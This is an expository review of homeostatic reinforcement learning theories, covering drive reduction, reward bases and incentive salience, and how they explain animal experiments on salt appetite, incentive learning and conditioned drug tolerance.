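The 2014 paper has two errors. It prints the competition inequality with "> 0", which would mean that thirst makes food more valuable, but the surrounding text describes an inhibitory effect. The 2011 and 2025 papers have the correct sign, "< 0". The 2014 paper also states that the drive becomes Euclidean distance when m = n = 1, but those exponents give the sum of the deviations. Euclidean distance requires m = n = 2.

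### Portions that overshoot the setpoint

The four properties hold only below the setpoint. Beyond it, more food increases deviation, so the value of a portion rises with its size, peaks and then falls, in an inverted U. With D = x², the reward for k units works out as

r = x² − (x − k)² = 2xk − k²

The first term, 2xk, is the multiplicative rule of earlier models, deprivation times amount. Keramati and Gutkin find this rule in several models, including decision field theory, which describes how a preference builds up during deliberation, and incentive salience theory also multiplies a learned value by a factor for the animal's present state. The second term, −k², is what the multiplicative rule leaves out. The table gives the value of each portion at deviation 3 under both rules:

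| Units of food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 | −7 |
| Deprivation × amount | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 42 |

When an animal is 3 units below its setpoint, a portion of 3 units has the highest value under drive reduction because it takes the animal exactly to the setpoint. Any portion above 6 units is a punishment because it leaves the animal further from the setpoint than when it started.

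The multiplicative rule has neither this downturn nor risk aversion, since an even chance of 0 or 2 units is worth half of 12, or 6, the same as one unit for certain. Keramati and Gutkin add that the earlier models can't explain competition between needs. This is true of models whose multiplier depends on one need alone, but a multiplicative rule would show competition if its multiplier were the slope of the drive at the present state. Multiplying that slope by the amount gives a first-order approximation to the reduction in any drive. With the running drive, the slope falls from 6 to about 4.2 when a thirst of 3 is added to a hunger of 3.

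The downturn is harder to observe than it looks from the table. If the animal can leave what it doesn't want, a 7-unit portion is worth as much as a 3-unit one, so value should level off at 9 as portions grow, instead of falling. An experimenter would have to use outcomes that the animal takes whole and deliver each portion all at once. If the food came in single units and the animal recalculated its deprivation after each, the multiplicative rule would give successive units values of 6, 4 and 2, and then 0 at the setpoint, which resembles satiety under drive reduction.

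### What could fix the shape

So far, the only reason for choosing n > m > 1 is that it produces the desired behavior, and the theory would be stronger if the shape of the drive had an independent basis. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution shaped the drive by confining each species to a narrow range of internal states. They propose that the probability p of finding an animal in a given state is proportional to e^(−D). Apart from a constant, drive then equals −ln p, which information theorists call surprise. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their theory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and likewise interprets both learning and the choice of action as minimizing surprise.

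With D = x², a deviation of 3 is then e⁹, or about 8,100, times rarer than the setpoint. Reward is the natural logarithm of how many times more common the new state is than the old one. The drink that takes an animal from deviation 3 to deviation 2 is worth 5 because the second state is e⁵, or about 148, times more common.

On this account, a biologist could in principle measure the exponents by recording how often animals are in each state. But those frequencies depend partly on the habitat. Animals in a drought are often short of water, so a drive fitted to them would assign little surprise to severe thirst. The relevant frequencies would have to be those that held while the species evolved, which nobody can record.

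Under this interpretation, if hunger and thirst occur independently, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add and the drive is a plain sum with m = 1. Needs compete only if large deviations occur together more often than independence would predict. Under the running drive, deviations of 3 in both needs are about 195 times more common, relative to the setpoint, than under a sum of squares.

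A second possibility is to derive drive from an animal's chance of survival. Yoshida and colleagues credit Hulme and colleagues with arguing that the drive function's properties are compatible with ecological survival curves, which relate the internal state to the probability of staying alive. This is a modest claim, because many functions have a minimum at the setpoint and rise on either side.

If drive is the probability of death, however, competition follows without any special choice of exponents, because an animal that eats may still die of thirst. Suppose a meal raises an animal's chance of surviving its hunger from 0.6 to 0.8. If nothing else threatens the animal, the meal is worth 0.2. If the animal also has an independent 0.5 chance of dying of thirst, the meal raises its overall chance of survival only from 0.3 to 0.4 and is worth 0.1.

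But a probability of death can't exceed 1, so its curve must eventually flatten, while x² keeps getting steeper. Suppose an animal will die overnight unless it finds 2 units of food. One unit for certain won't save it, but an even chance of 0 or 2 units gives it a 50% chance of living. It should therefore gamble, although the power formula favors the sure unit. The two shapes can agree near the setpoint but make opposite predictions under extreme deprivation.

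A survival curve doesn't have to be symmetrical. A body temperature 5°C above normal is more dangerous to a person than one 5°C below, but Keramati and Gutkin's formula assigns both the same drive.

### Do two free exponents fit too much?

One referee of the 2014 paper objected that n and m were "arbitrary" and that adding such parameters undermined the claim to explain behavior as optimal. Another suspected that the quantitative results came from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". Keramati and Gutkin replied that the main patterns hold for a wide range of values. They also said they had chosen each simulation's parameters to match the first part of an experiment and then used the same values to predict the rest.

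The first reply is convincing for the four properties, because their direction depends only on the condition n > m > 1, but it doesn't settle the sizes of the effects. With a single need, only the ratio n/m matters. The pairs (n = 4, m = 2) and (n = 6, m = 3) both give D = x², so no experiment on hunger alone can distinguish them. They differ once there is a second need. If hunger and thirst both have a deviation of 3, a unit of food is worth 2.9 under the first pair and 2.1 under the second.

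This suggests how an experimenter could determine the exponents. If food proved 1.4 times as valuable at deviation 4 as at deviation 3, the ratio n/m would be 2. If adding a thirst of 3 then reduced the value of food at deviation 3 by 42%, m would be 2 and n would be 4. With both exponents fixed, the formula would predict that a thirst of 6 reduces that value by 82%.

The choice of units also affects the calculated value of an outcome, though less obviously. In the formula, a deviation of 3 in food counts the same as a deviation of 3 in water, but no natural scale makes a gram of food equivalent to a gram of water. If the modeler measured water in units half as large, the same thirst would be a deviation of 6 instead of 3, and the calculated value of the food would fall from 2.9 to 0.9. Each need beyond the first therefore adds a scale factor that the experimenter has to estimate, and every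 need has its own setpoint. A model of two needs has five adjustable numbers: two exponents, two setpoints and one relative scale.

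## How learned values follow a change of need

The drive formula gives the reward of a drink at the moment an animal takes it. But before it drinks, the animal has to decide whether to go to the spout, and it bases that decision on values it learned earlier, perhaps when its needs were different.

### The stored-value problem

Suppose a rat starts every trial 3 units short of water and learns to press a lever that delivers 1 unit. With D = x², each drink gives a reward of 5, so a model-free learner eventually stores a value of 5 for pressing the lever. Then the rat drinks its fill. Another unit would now bring a reward of −1, but the stored value is still 5, so the rat keeps pressing.

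Only further experience corrects the value. If the learning rate is 0.2 and the rat now starts each trial at its setpoint, the first unwanted drink produces a prediction error of −1 − 5 = −6 and lowers the value to 3.8. The value turns negative only after the ninth such drink. Conversely, a rat that learned about the lever while sated would have stored a value of −1 and would leave the lever alone when dehydrated, which could be fatal.

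Defining reward as drive reduction doesn't make learned values follow a change of need. The reward for each drink is correct when it arrives, but the stored value reflects the rat's need at the time of learning. A solution has to store something other than a single value, or adjust that value when the need changes.

### A value for each internal state

Keramati and Gutkin's basic model treats "thirsty" and "sated" as different states, so a rat that has pressed a lever in both can change its behavior as soon as its thirst changes. But, as Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, the animal must experience an internal state before it can learn whether an action is good or bad in that state. When a need is entirely new, the learner can rely only on its starting value, which is usually zero.

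Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) add in *Reward Bases* that such a learner has to learn from experience that thirst makes water more valuable. It also has many more values to learn. In a room with 36 positions, two needs with 10 levels each would require 36 × 10 × 10 = 3,600 values.

A learner that generalizes between similar states could do better. With D = x², the reward for 1 unit of water at a deficit of x is 2x − 1 (for deficits of at least 1), so a rat that knew the values at deficits of 1 and 2 could extrapolate to 3. But a rat whose need had never varied would know the value at only one deficit, which isn't enough to extrapolate from.

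### A value computed from the predicted outcome

A model-based learner can instead store what the lever delivers and work out its value when needed. In one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent learns to predict the outcome's sensory properties, uses them to estimate how the outcome will change its internal state, and calculates how much its present drive would fall. A rat that expects 1 unit of water therefore computes a value of 5 when it is 3 units short and −1 at its setpoint, without pressing the lever again. This works in an unfamiliar state only if the rat's drive function is already correct there, so evolution would have to supply that function.

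Many model-based learners use remembered values for outcomes instead of computing them from the current need. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes planning as a search through a tree of possible futures, with the value of an outcome at each leaf. If those values come from memory, a rat that has only ever found strong salt disgusting will still expect it to be disgusting when its body needs salt. The rat may know exactly which lever produces salt, but it will have to taste the salt again before it wants it.

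### A separate value for each need

Millidge and colleagues propose that animals learn how much of each kind of reward to expect and then weight these amounts by current need. For each kind of reward i, such as food or water, the learner has its own value Vᵢ and its own prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The overall value of a situation is then

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

where mᵢ is the current strength of need i. Suppose one lever delivers 1 unit of water and another 2 units of food. A rat with a weight of 6 for water and 1 for food values the levers at 6 and 2. Once it has drunk enough for the water weight to fall to zero, the values are 0 and 2, and it switches to food without having to press either lever again.

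Millidge and colleagues call the separate rewards "reward bases". The method is still model-free, because it learns every Vᵢ by ordinary temporal-difference learning. It also needs little memory. In their simulated room, with 36 positions and three kinds of reward, the method stored 36 × 3 = 108 values. An alternative method, the successor representation, performed about as well but stored 1,296 numbers, because it records how often each position leads to every other.

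Millidge and colleagues suggest that each weight could be proportional to the distance below the setpoint, so that a surplus gives a negative weight. If the weight is the slope of the drive, which is 2x for a distance x, the rule becomes the multiplicative one used in earlier models and tends to overvalue large portions in the same way.

### Incentive salience

Incentive salience is the property of a cue that attracts an animal to it. The idea grew out of work by the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts, and Toates added in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's current bodily state. Supporters of the theory call this pull "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself.

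Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express the idea with a factor κ (kappa), which represents the current physiological state. They give two forms:

multiplicative: κr + γV(s′)

additive: r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward associated with the cue and V(s′) is the learned value of what follows. If the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and both forms reduce to the ordinary learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1. The stored value doesn't change, so the effect disappears when the animal returns to the state it was in during learning.

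The multiplicative form can strengthen or weaken a cue's effect but can't turn avoidance into approach. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an unpleasant cue has a learned value of −1.3. Multiplying this by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, which would make the cue even more repellent. The additive form adds the natural logarithm of κ, about 1.6, which gives 0.3 and makes the cue mildly attractive. Zhang and colleagues use the multiplicative form for most changes of need and the additive form when a cue switches between bad and good. This makes the model less predictive, because one has to know in advance which form will apply.

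Each appetite has its own κ, which acts mainly on cues for its own reward. A single stored value does not contain enough information for this. If two levers both had a value of −1.3, one because it predicted salt and the other because it predicted a bitter taste, a salt appetite should change only the first lever's value. Dayan and Berridge therefore conclude that the animal must predict which outcome will follow as well as its value, and they class the process as a simple kind of model-based learning.

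Under this formula, need also acts most strongly on cues close to the reward, because κ applies to r and leaves γV(s′) unchanged. Suppose an early cue leads to a late cue, which leads to a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. If κ rises from 1 to 3 in the multiplicative form, the late cue's value rises from 1 to 3 but the early cue's stays at 0.9. In the reward-bases model, tripling the weight would triple both values, to 3 and 2.7. Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which changing the value of a food immediately altered responses to cues paired directly with it, but had less effect on cues paired only with those first cues. That pattern fits the κ formula better, although they note that the more remote cues may instead trigger fixed responses without bringing the food to mind.

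### The salt-cue experiment

The best test uses a need the animal has never felt, because this rules out earlier learning in that state. Laboratory rats eat plenty of sodium, so sodium shortage is new to them. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used sodium shortage to test whether a cue for something disgusting could become attractive before the rat had any chance to relearn the cue's value.

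Researchers trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When the first lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube delivered a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by a sugar solution, and the third by nothing. Pressing a lever neither prevented the salt nor produced the sugar. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

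Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong salt appetite, and the next day showed them the levers without delivering any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, and every rat stayed within 8 cm of it after its first appearance. Their responses to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

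When the rats later tasted the salt while short of sodium, they showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before, but they didn't approach the lever any more often. After several days with free access to salt, their sodium levels recovered and the lever repelled them again, though less strongly than at first. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they liked it, so a learner that stored a single value for the lever should still have found it attractive.

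A single stored value and planning with remembered values both predict that the depleted rats would avoid the lever. A learner with a separate value for each internal state would have had no value for the new one, so it would have neither approached nor avoided the lever. The rats approached it, which leaves three possible explanations: a value computed from predicted effects on the body, separate values weighted by need, and the additive form of incentive salience.

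In their reward-bases simulation of the experiment, Millidge and colleagues assumed that rats can sense how much salt they receive and have an inborn value basis for it. But if the weight for salt is proportional to the sodium deficit, a rat at its setpoint should be indifferent to the lever, whereas the trained rats fled from it. The rats must therefore have had a sodium surplus during training, or disliked the solution for some other reason, such as its effect on thirst. Drive reduction can explain the aversion without a prior surplus, because a large dose of salt takes a rat away from its setpoint and is punishing even if the rat starts there.

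Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies that found the same effect without levers. Sodium-depleted rats drank more of an almond or banana solution that had previously accompanied salt, or returned to a place where they had received it. It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that rats' dopamine cells also reverse their response to the taste of salt after depletion. It describes salt as the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding as the body's needs change. Rats may have an inborn mechanism for finding sodium that they lack for other nutrients.

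### Incentive learning

In experiments on lever pressing, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a change of need often does not affect how much a rat will work for a reward until the rat has tasted that reward in the new state. They call this incentive learning. Typically, rats learn to press a lever for a food at one level of hunger. Experimenters then make the rats more or less hungry and let them press without receiving any food. Rats that have already eaten the food at the new level of hunger adjust their pressing, while the others press much as before.

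The rats taste the food in another cage, away from the lever, so tasting can't produce a prediction error for pressing, and a model-free learner would not change the lever's stored value. The rats must know which food the lever delivers and combine this with what they have learned about the food. A planner with remembered outcome values would do this, but not one with a complete drive function, which could have computed the food's new value without tasting it.

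The difference between salt and other foods can't fully explain the conflict, because Robinson and Berridge report the same failure in experiments with salt. Rats that had learned to obtain salt by their own actions didn't pursue it when first sodium-depleted until they had tasted it again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever in their own experiment worked differently because it was a distinctive cue that the appetite made attractive in itself, so the rats didn't have to judge what an action would bring.

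This proposal can also account for an awkward earlier result. In some experiments, sodium depletion immediately increased rats' pressing on a lever that delivered salt, apparently without the rats needing to taste salt again. Robinson and Berridge note that these rats associated the lever distinctively with salt, so it served both as a cue and as something to press. But it is easy to call an association distinctive after seeing the result. A stronger test would train one group of rats to press one of two identical levers for salt, and another group with levers that looked and sounded different. On Robinson and Berridge's account, only the second group should press more when first depleted.

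### Preferences learned in hunger

In a third group of experiments, animals learned about two equally good options in different states. Millidge and colleagues cite a study of fish that first met one stimulus when hungry and an equally palatable one when sated. The fish later chose the stimulus they had met when hungry substantially more often. Alex Kacelnik, Lorena Pompilio and their colleagues found that starlings and locusts also favoured the option they had met when hungrier.

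If drive is D = x², where x is the food deficit, a unit of food is worth 7 to an animal that is 4 units short and 3 to one that is 2 units short. An animal that learned about one option at each deficit and stored these values will prefer the option worth 7, however hungry it is now. An animal that computed values from its present need would be indifferent, since either option would reduce its drive by the same amount.

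The basic reward-bases model also predicts indifference, so Millidge and colleagues modify it by multiplying each prediction error by a weight for the current need, which makes hungry animals learn faster. In the version they derive, the update is multiplied by this weight twice, so halving the weight cuts the learning rate to a quarter. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 at a weight of 1 and 0.05 at a weight of 0.5. After five trials with a reward of 1, the hungry animal has learned a value of 0.67 and the less hungry one a value of 0.23. With enough trials, both values approach 1 and the preference should disappear, whereas values of 7 and 3 would stay apart however long training lasted. Comparing short and long training would therefore show whether hunger affects what value animals learn or only how fast they learn it.

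The modification also limits how the model can explain the salt-cue experiment. If the weight for salt had been zero during training, the rats would have learned nothing about the salt lever. A negative weight would have allowed learning, because its square is positive. The explanation therefore depends again on the rats having had a sodium surplus.

The options were equal, so the animals need not have lost anything by preferring one over the other. A more demanding experiment would teach the animal about the better option when its need was low. For example, an animal could learn about 1 unit of food at a deficit of 4, for a stored value of 7, and about 2 units at a deficit of 2, for a stored value of 4. At a deficit of 4 the larger portion is worth 12, so choosing the smaller one would show that the animal was following the stored values rather than its present need.

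### Prediction or accommodation

Millidge and colleagues argue that homeostatic models can't explain the salt-cue result, because these models learn one overall value and can update it after a change of need only once the animal experiences the reward again. This is true of Keramati and Gutkin's model-free version but not of their model-based one, which can compute a new value as soon as the deficit appears. But the model-based version wrongly predicts that lever pressing will change before the animal tastes the reward again, and that animals will be indifferent between equal options learned about in different states.

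So the theory allows all three results but does not predict them as a set. Its definition of reward specifies what an outcome is worth in a given state, but not whether the animal retrieves an old value or calculates a new one. Combining several learners in one brain is plausible, and Dayan and Berridge discuss a rule for dividing control between them. Under this rule, the model-based system controls behaviour early in training, and the model-free system takes over once practice has made its values reliable. If researchers fixed the rule beforehand, it would predict that heavily practised responses change little when the animal's need changes.

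Some experiments do find such resistance when researchers make a food worthless by pairing it with illness, but Dayan and Berridge offer a second explanation. After long training, an animal may predict only "something tasty" rather than a particular food. It would then keep responding even though it was still using a model, so persistence alone can't show which kind of learner is in control.

A better test of the homeostatic account would use the shape of the drive. Rats could learn three cues, for small, medium and large doses of salt, and then become short of sodium for the first time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a change of need should preserve the order of preference within such a series, so the least unpleasant option remains the best. This is one reason they add log κ instead of multiplying by a negative number. Drive reduction implies that the order depends on the size of the deficit.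 The table shows the value of each dose with D = x², using a weight of 2x for reward bases and an illustrative increase of 10 for the additive form of incentive salience.

| Account | Deficit | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Drive reduction | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Drive reduction | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Reward bases | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reward bases | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
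| Additive incentive salience | Any, if κ adds 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Drive reduction predicts that mildly depleted rats will prefer the cue for the smallest dose and severely depleted rats the cue for the largest. Reward bases with these weights predict a preference for the largest dose in both cases, and additive incentive salience predicts a preference for the smallest. To test this, the largest dose would have to more than correct a mild deficit, and the rats would have to be able to judge the doses by taste.

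## Acting before a deficit arises

The rats in the salt-cue experiment were already short of sodium when the lever appeared. But the anticipatory responses that counted against Hull's theory begin while the body is still at its setpoint, and prepare it for a coming disturbance. In one kind, the conditioned compensatory response, the animal learns to respond to a cue with a bodily change opposite to the disturbance that usually follows.

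Young (2003), in *Intra-Administration Associations and Ethanol Tolerance*, describes an early case. In 1937 Subkov and Zilov repeatedly injected dogs with adrenaline, which speeds up the heart. By the sixth injection the effect was much weaker. When the researchers injected an inert solution instead, the dogs' heart rates fell sharply. Nothing had sped up their hearts this time, so the slowing moved them away from their setpoint.

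### Ethanol and body temperature

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, lowers body temperature. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham used this effect to study anticipation in rats. According to Woods and Ramsay (2000), in *Pavlovian influences over food and drug intake*, each rat received ethanol after one stimulus and a placebo after another, over many trials. Keramati and Gutkin redraw the results for the ethanol stimulus, showing temperatures 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after each daily injection. The rats cooled significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats were given the stimulus without ethanol, and their temperature rose significantly above normal. After four days without ethanol this rise had weakened, and when the rats received ethanol again they cooled more than they had at the end of training.

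The rats' tolerance depended on the stimulus as well as on how much ethanol they had received in the past. When some of the tolerant rats received ethanol after the placebo stimulus, they cooled again, although the same dose had not affected them on an earlier trial. Reduced sensitivity to ethanol alone would not explain this difference.

Handling can also warm a rat. York and Regan (1982), in *Conditioned and unconditioned influences on body temperature and ethanol hypothermia*, found that moving a rat's cage raised the rat's temperature by 1.3°C within an hour. Mansfield and Cunningham's rats showed little or no temperature change on placebo trials, so handling can't explain the warming unless the rats were handled differently on ethanol trials. Crowell, Hinson and Siegel (1981), in *The role of conditional drug responses in tolerance to the hypothermic effects of ethanol*, also found that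 rats showed tolerance with the usual cues and warmed after a placebo. In *Attenuation of ethanol tolerance by a novel stimulus*, a bright strobe light made fully tolerant rats cool sharply after an injection. The light could hardly have undone a lasting change in the rats' tissues, but it could have interrupted an active response.

Two further experiments suggest that animals learn about the cooling rather than the drug. In *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance*, mice received ethanol for five days in chambers warm enough to prevent cooling. On the sixth day, at room temperature, they cooled about as much as mice that had received only saline. The paper rules out conditioned responses as the cause of the difference between groups, but the result still fits drive reduction, because a mouse that never cools has no deviation to learn from. Woods and Ramsay describe the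 reverse case, in which rats learned to warm themselves at a signal that preceded time in a cold room. When these rats first received ethanol, together with the signal, they cooled less than other rats.

Some cues don't produce conditioned tolerance, however. In *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, Cunningham and Hallett gave rats one flavour before ethanol and another before saline, 16 times each. The rats became tolerant and learned to dislike the ethanol flavour, but they were equally tolerant after either flavour. They had evidently learned what the flavour predicted without using it to regulate their temperature. A learner that used every available signal to limit its deviations would have used the flavour, so the response probably depends on more specialized connections between cues and reflexes. Young also expected the first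 trace of ethanol in the body to act as a cue for the rest of the dose, as happens with morphine, but found no such effect.

The evidence in people is weaker. *Expectation versus conditioning in human tolerance to alcohol* found no significant tolerance specific to the laboratory over four sessions, and no significant compensatory response to a placebo. Mansfield and Cunningham's rats took eight days to stop showing the drop in temperature, so four sessions may have been too few.

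### Heroin and place

The psychologist Shepard Siegel applied the same reasoning to painkillers. In *Morphine tolerance acquisition as an associative process* (1977), he reports that rats became more sensitive to pain when given a placebo with the cues that usually accompanied morphine. He argued that the drug keeps its full effect, but a learned response to the cues cancels part of it. Tolerance should therefore fade if the cues repeatedly occur without the drug. Crowell, Hinson and Siegel later found that repeated placebo injections reduced tolerance to ethanol in rats.

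If tolerance depends on cues, a dose that an animal survives in a familiar place could kill it elsewhere. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, tested this with rats that had received heroin in one setting and a sugar solution in another. They then gave all the rats a larger dose of heroin than usual, half of the rats in each setting. Florida Tech's *Classically Conditioned Drug Tolerance* reports that 32% died in the heroin setting and 64% in the sugar setting. Siegel and colleagues point out that the groups had the same history of heroin use, so past exposure can't account for the difference.

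In *The heroin overdose mystery*, Siegel (2016) proposes that this explains some human overdoses and argues that prevention programmes should teach users about the role of drug cues. The human evidence is thin. *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death*, a case report, describes his interviews with 10 overdose survivors, seven of whom had taken the drug in unusual circumstances. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people took heroin in unusual circumstances without harm. The case report also lists other causes, such as unexpectedly strong street drugs and a return to the old dose after abstinence. *Narrative review of the scientific and methodological explanations for 101 mechanisms of opioid tolerance* distinguishes several kinds of tolerance, including changes in nerve cells and changes that reduce how much of the drug reaches its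 receptors, so learning is at most one contributor to tolerance.

### Eating as a disturbance

Anticipation of drugs is probably a by-product of a more useful ability. In a 1991 paper, "The eating paradox: how we tolerate food", Stephen Woods argued that eating itself disturbs the body. An animal has to eat to survive, but a meal pushes its blood glucose well above the usual level. If the body waited for glucose to rise before it reacted, every large meal would cause a large surge.

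Woods and Ramsay describe how the body limits the surge in blood glucose after a meal. The taste or smell of food causes the brain to send a signal along the vagus nerve to the pancreas, which releases insulin before glucose from the meal reaches the blood. When researchers cut the nerve or block its signal, blood glucose rises after meals to levels like those in diabetes. Rats can also learn to release insulin in response to an arbitrary odour, a sound or a time of day that regularly precedes food, and they stop if the food no longer follows.

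A rat's blood glucose falls slightly before every spontaneous meal. Woods and Ramsay interpret this fall as preparation for a meal that the rat is about to begin, because it comes after a small rise in insulin. Without that interpretation, the fall would seem to support Hull, since it looks like a deficit that makes the rat eat. Woods and Ramsay add that artificial reductions in fuel do make animals eat, but only when the reductions are far larger than those seen in freely feeding animals.

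Preparation also affects how large a meal animals can tolerate. Rats with constant access to food eat 10 to 15 meals a day. They can manage on fewer, larger meals if these come at predictable times, but they need several days to adapt. Animals that can't release insulin in advance eat many very small meals and don't tolerate large ones.

### How much to prepare

Drive reduction can explain these responses because a small deviation now may prevent a larger one later. Suppose that drive is D = x², where x is the deviation from normal temperature, and that γ is 0.9. A rat at its normal temperature meets a cue and can warm itself at the first step. Ethanol lowers its temperature by 4 units at the second step, and its temperature returns to normal at the third. If the rat does nothing, its total discounted drive is 0 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. If it first warms itself by 2 units, it is 2 units too warm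 and then 2 units too cold, so the total is 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6.

| Advance warming | Drive before the drop | Drive after the drop | Discounted drive | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 14.4 | −1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9.1 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 7.6 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9.9 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 | −1.60 |

Warming by 4 would cancel the drop, but it is worse than doing nothing because the rat experiences the full deviation earlier, when it counts for more. For a drop of size d, the best amount of warming is γd/(1 + γ), which is about 1.9 here. Compensation should therefore be partial, and it should also depend on how reliable the cue is. If ethanol follows only half the time, and the warmth otherwise lasts through the second step, the best amount falls to about 0.95.

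Mansfield and Cunningham's rats compensated almost completely, which seems to contradict this calculation, but the calculation assumes that the rat has to stay warm for a whole step before the drop. If its warming response builds up at the same rate as the ethanol's effect, the two can cancel without an earlier deviation, and full compensation is best. A longer disturbance also justifies more preparation. If the cold lasts three steps and the rat's warming lasts as long, the best amount is about 2.8. To test the theory's prediction about the amount of compensation, an experimenter would have to control the delay between the animal's response and the disturbance.

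### How the response is learned

A model-free learner doesn't discover the benefit immediately. Suppose it can either do nothing or warm itself by 2, and its learning rate is 0.2. The first time it warms itself, its drive rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. Its estimate of future reward is still 0, so the value of warming falls from 0 to −0.8. Doing nothing still has a value of 0, so it looks better.

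With more trials, the rat learns what follows each choice. If its temperature is normal when the ethanol takes effect, it receives a reward of −16 for the drop and +16 when it recovers one step later, so being at normal temperature just before the drop is worth −16 + 0.9 × 16 = −1.6. If it has warmed itself by 2, the drop takes it from 2 above normal to 2 below. It receives 0 for the drop and +4 when it recovers, so being 2 above normal just before the drop is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Temporal-difference learning passes these values back to the cue, where doing nothing is then worth 0.9 × −1.6 = −1.44 and warming is worth −4 + 0.9 × 3.6 = −0.76. The rat now prefers to warm itself, provided that it kept trying this response while warming still looked worse than doing nothing.

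Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 simulation simplified the problem. On each trial, an agent received a cue and chose between a warming response and doing nothing. An hour later it received ethanol regardless of its choice, and its temperature was then measured four times at half-hour intervals. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more frequent and the drop in temperature shrank. When the ethanol stopped, the agents became too warm, as the rats had.

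The simulation scored each choice by adding up the discounted falls in drive over the next 24 hours. The agents therefore received the long-term result of each choice as a single number and didn't have to pass value back from one moment to the next. Keramati and Gutkin also fixed the strength and timing of the response in advance, so the simulation shows that drive reduction favours this response over none, but it can't show that a learner would find the right amount of warming.

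Yoshida and colleagues simulate a related case in which a bell rings before a cold challenge. The agent learns to shiver when the bell rings but not before, which keeps its temperature close to the setpoint.

### Reflexes and allostasis

Woods and Ramsay's explanation doesn't require reward. Cooling triggers a warming reflex, and after a cue has been paired with cooling enough times, the cue triggers the same reflex. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. Keramati and Gutkin's agents instead choose to warm themselves because of the consequences, which is instrumental learning. Mansfield and Cunningham's results fit both explanations, since the cue predicted ethanol and warming reduced the temperature deviation.

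An experimenter could test whether the rat learned to warm itself from the consequences or by a conditioned reflex by making the response harmful. Suppose that whenever the rat warmed itself by 2 units, a device cooled it by 8 units instead of 4. Warming would then give a discounted drive of 4 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.4, compared with 14.4 for doing nothing. A rat that learned from consequences should stop warming itself, while a conditioned reflex should persist because the cue still predicts cold.

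Allostasis, an idea associated with the neuroscientist Peter Sterling, makes prediction central to regulation. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, expecting a demand shifts the setpoint, and the body then corrects the resulting deviation. A cue for cold might raise a rat's temperature setpoint by 2 units, so a rat at normal temperature would be too cold and would warm itself. Reward plays no part in this process. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent with fixed setpoints can also appear allostatic, because reinforcement learning takes future deviations into account. They also allow for a version of the theory in which setpoints move, so it is compatible with allostasis.

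Moving and fixed setpoints could produce the same temperature record, but they give warmth a different value during the cue. If the setpoint has risen by 2, warming by 2 immediately removes a drive of 4. If it hasn't, the same warming adds a drive of 4 and is worthwhile only if it reduces the later drop. To distinguish the two, researchers could offer a rat brief warmth that always wears off before the cold arrives. A rat with a raised setpoint should want it, but one with a fixed setpoint should learn to refuse it, because it would add a drive of 4 without reducing the discounted drive of 14.4 from the cold.

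Keramati and Gutkin propose a different test, which is whether animals can learn an arbitrary anticipatory action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold. Their own theory implies that animals can, whereas they say that on the allostatic view anticipatory responses are only reflexes.

Some experiments come close to this test. Woods and Ramsay trained rats to walk on a treadmill and then gave them enough ethanol to make them spend 30 to 40 seconds of each minute off the belt. After 11 sessions of walking under ethanol, the rats spent less than 10 seconds off it. Rats that had received the same amount of ethanol at other times of day still spent about 40 seconds off the belt when they first walked under ethanol. Walking is a voluntary action, but Woods and Ramsay note that either instrumental or Pavlovian learning could explain the improvement. And the rats corrected their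 steps after the ethanol had taken effect, so they were not preparing for a disturbance.

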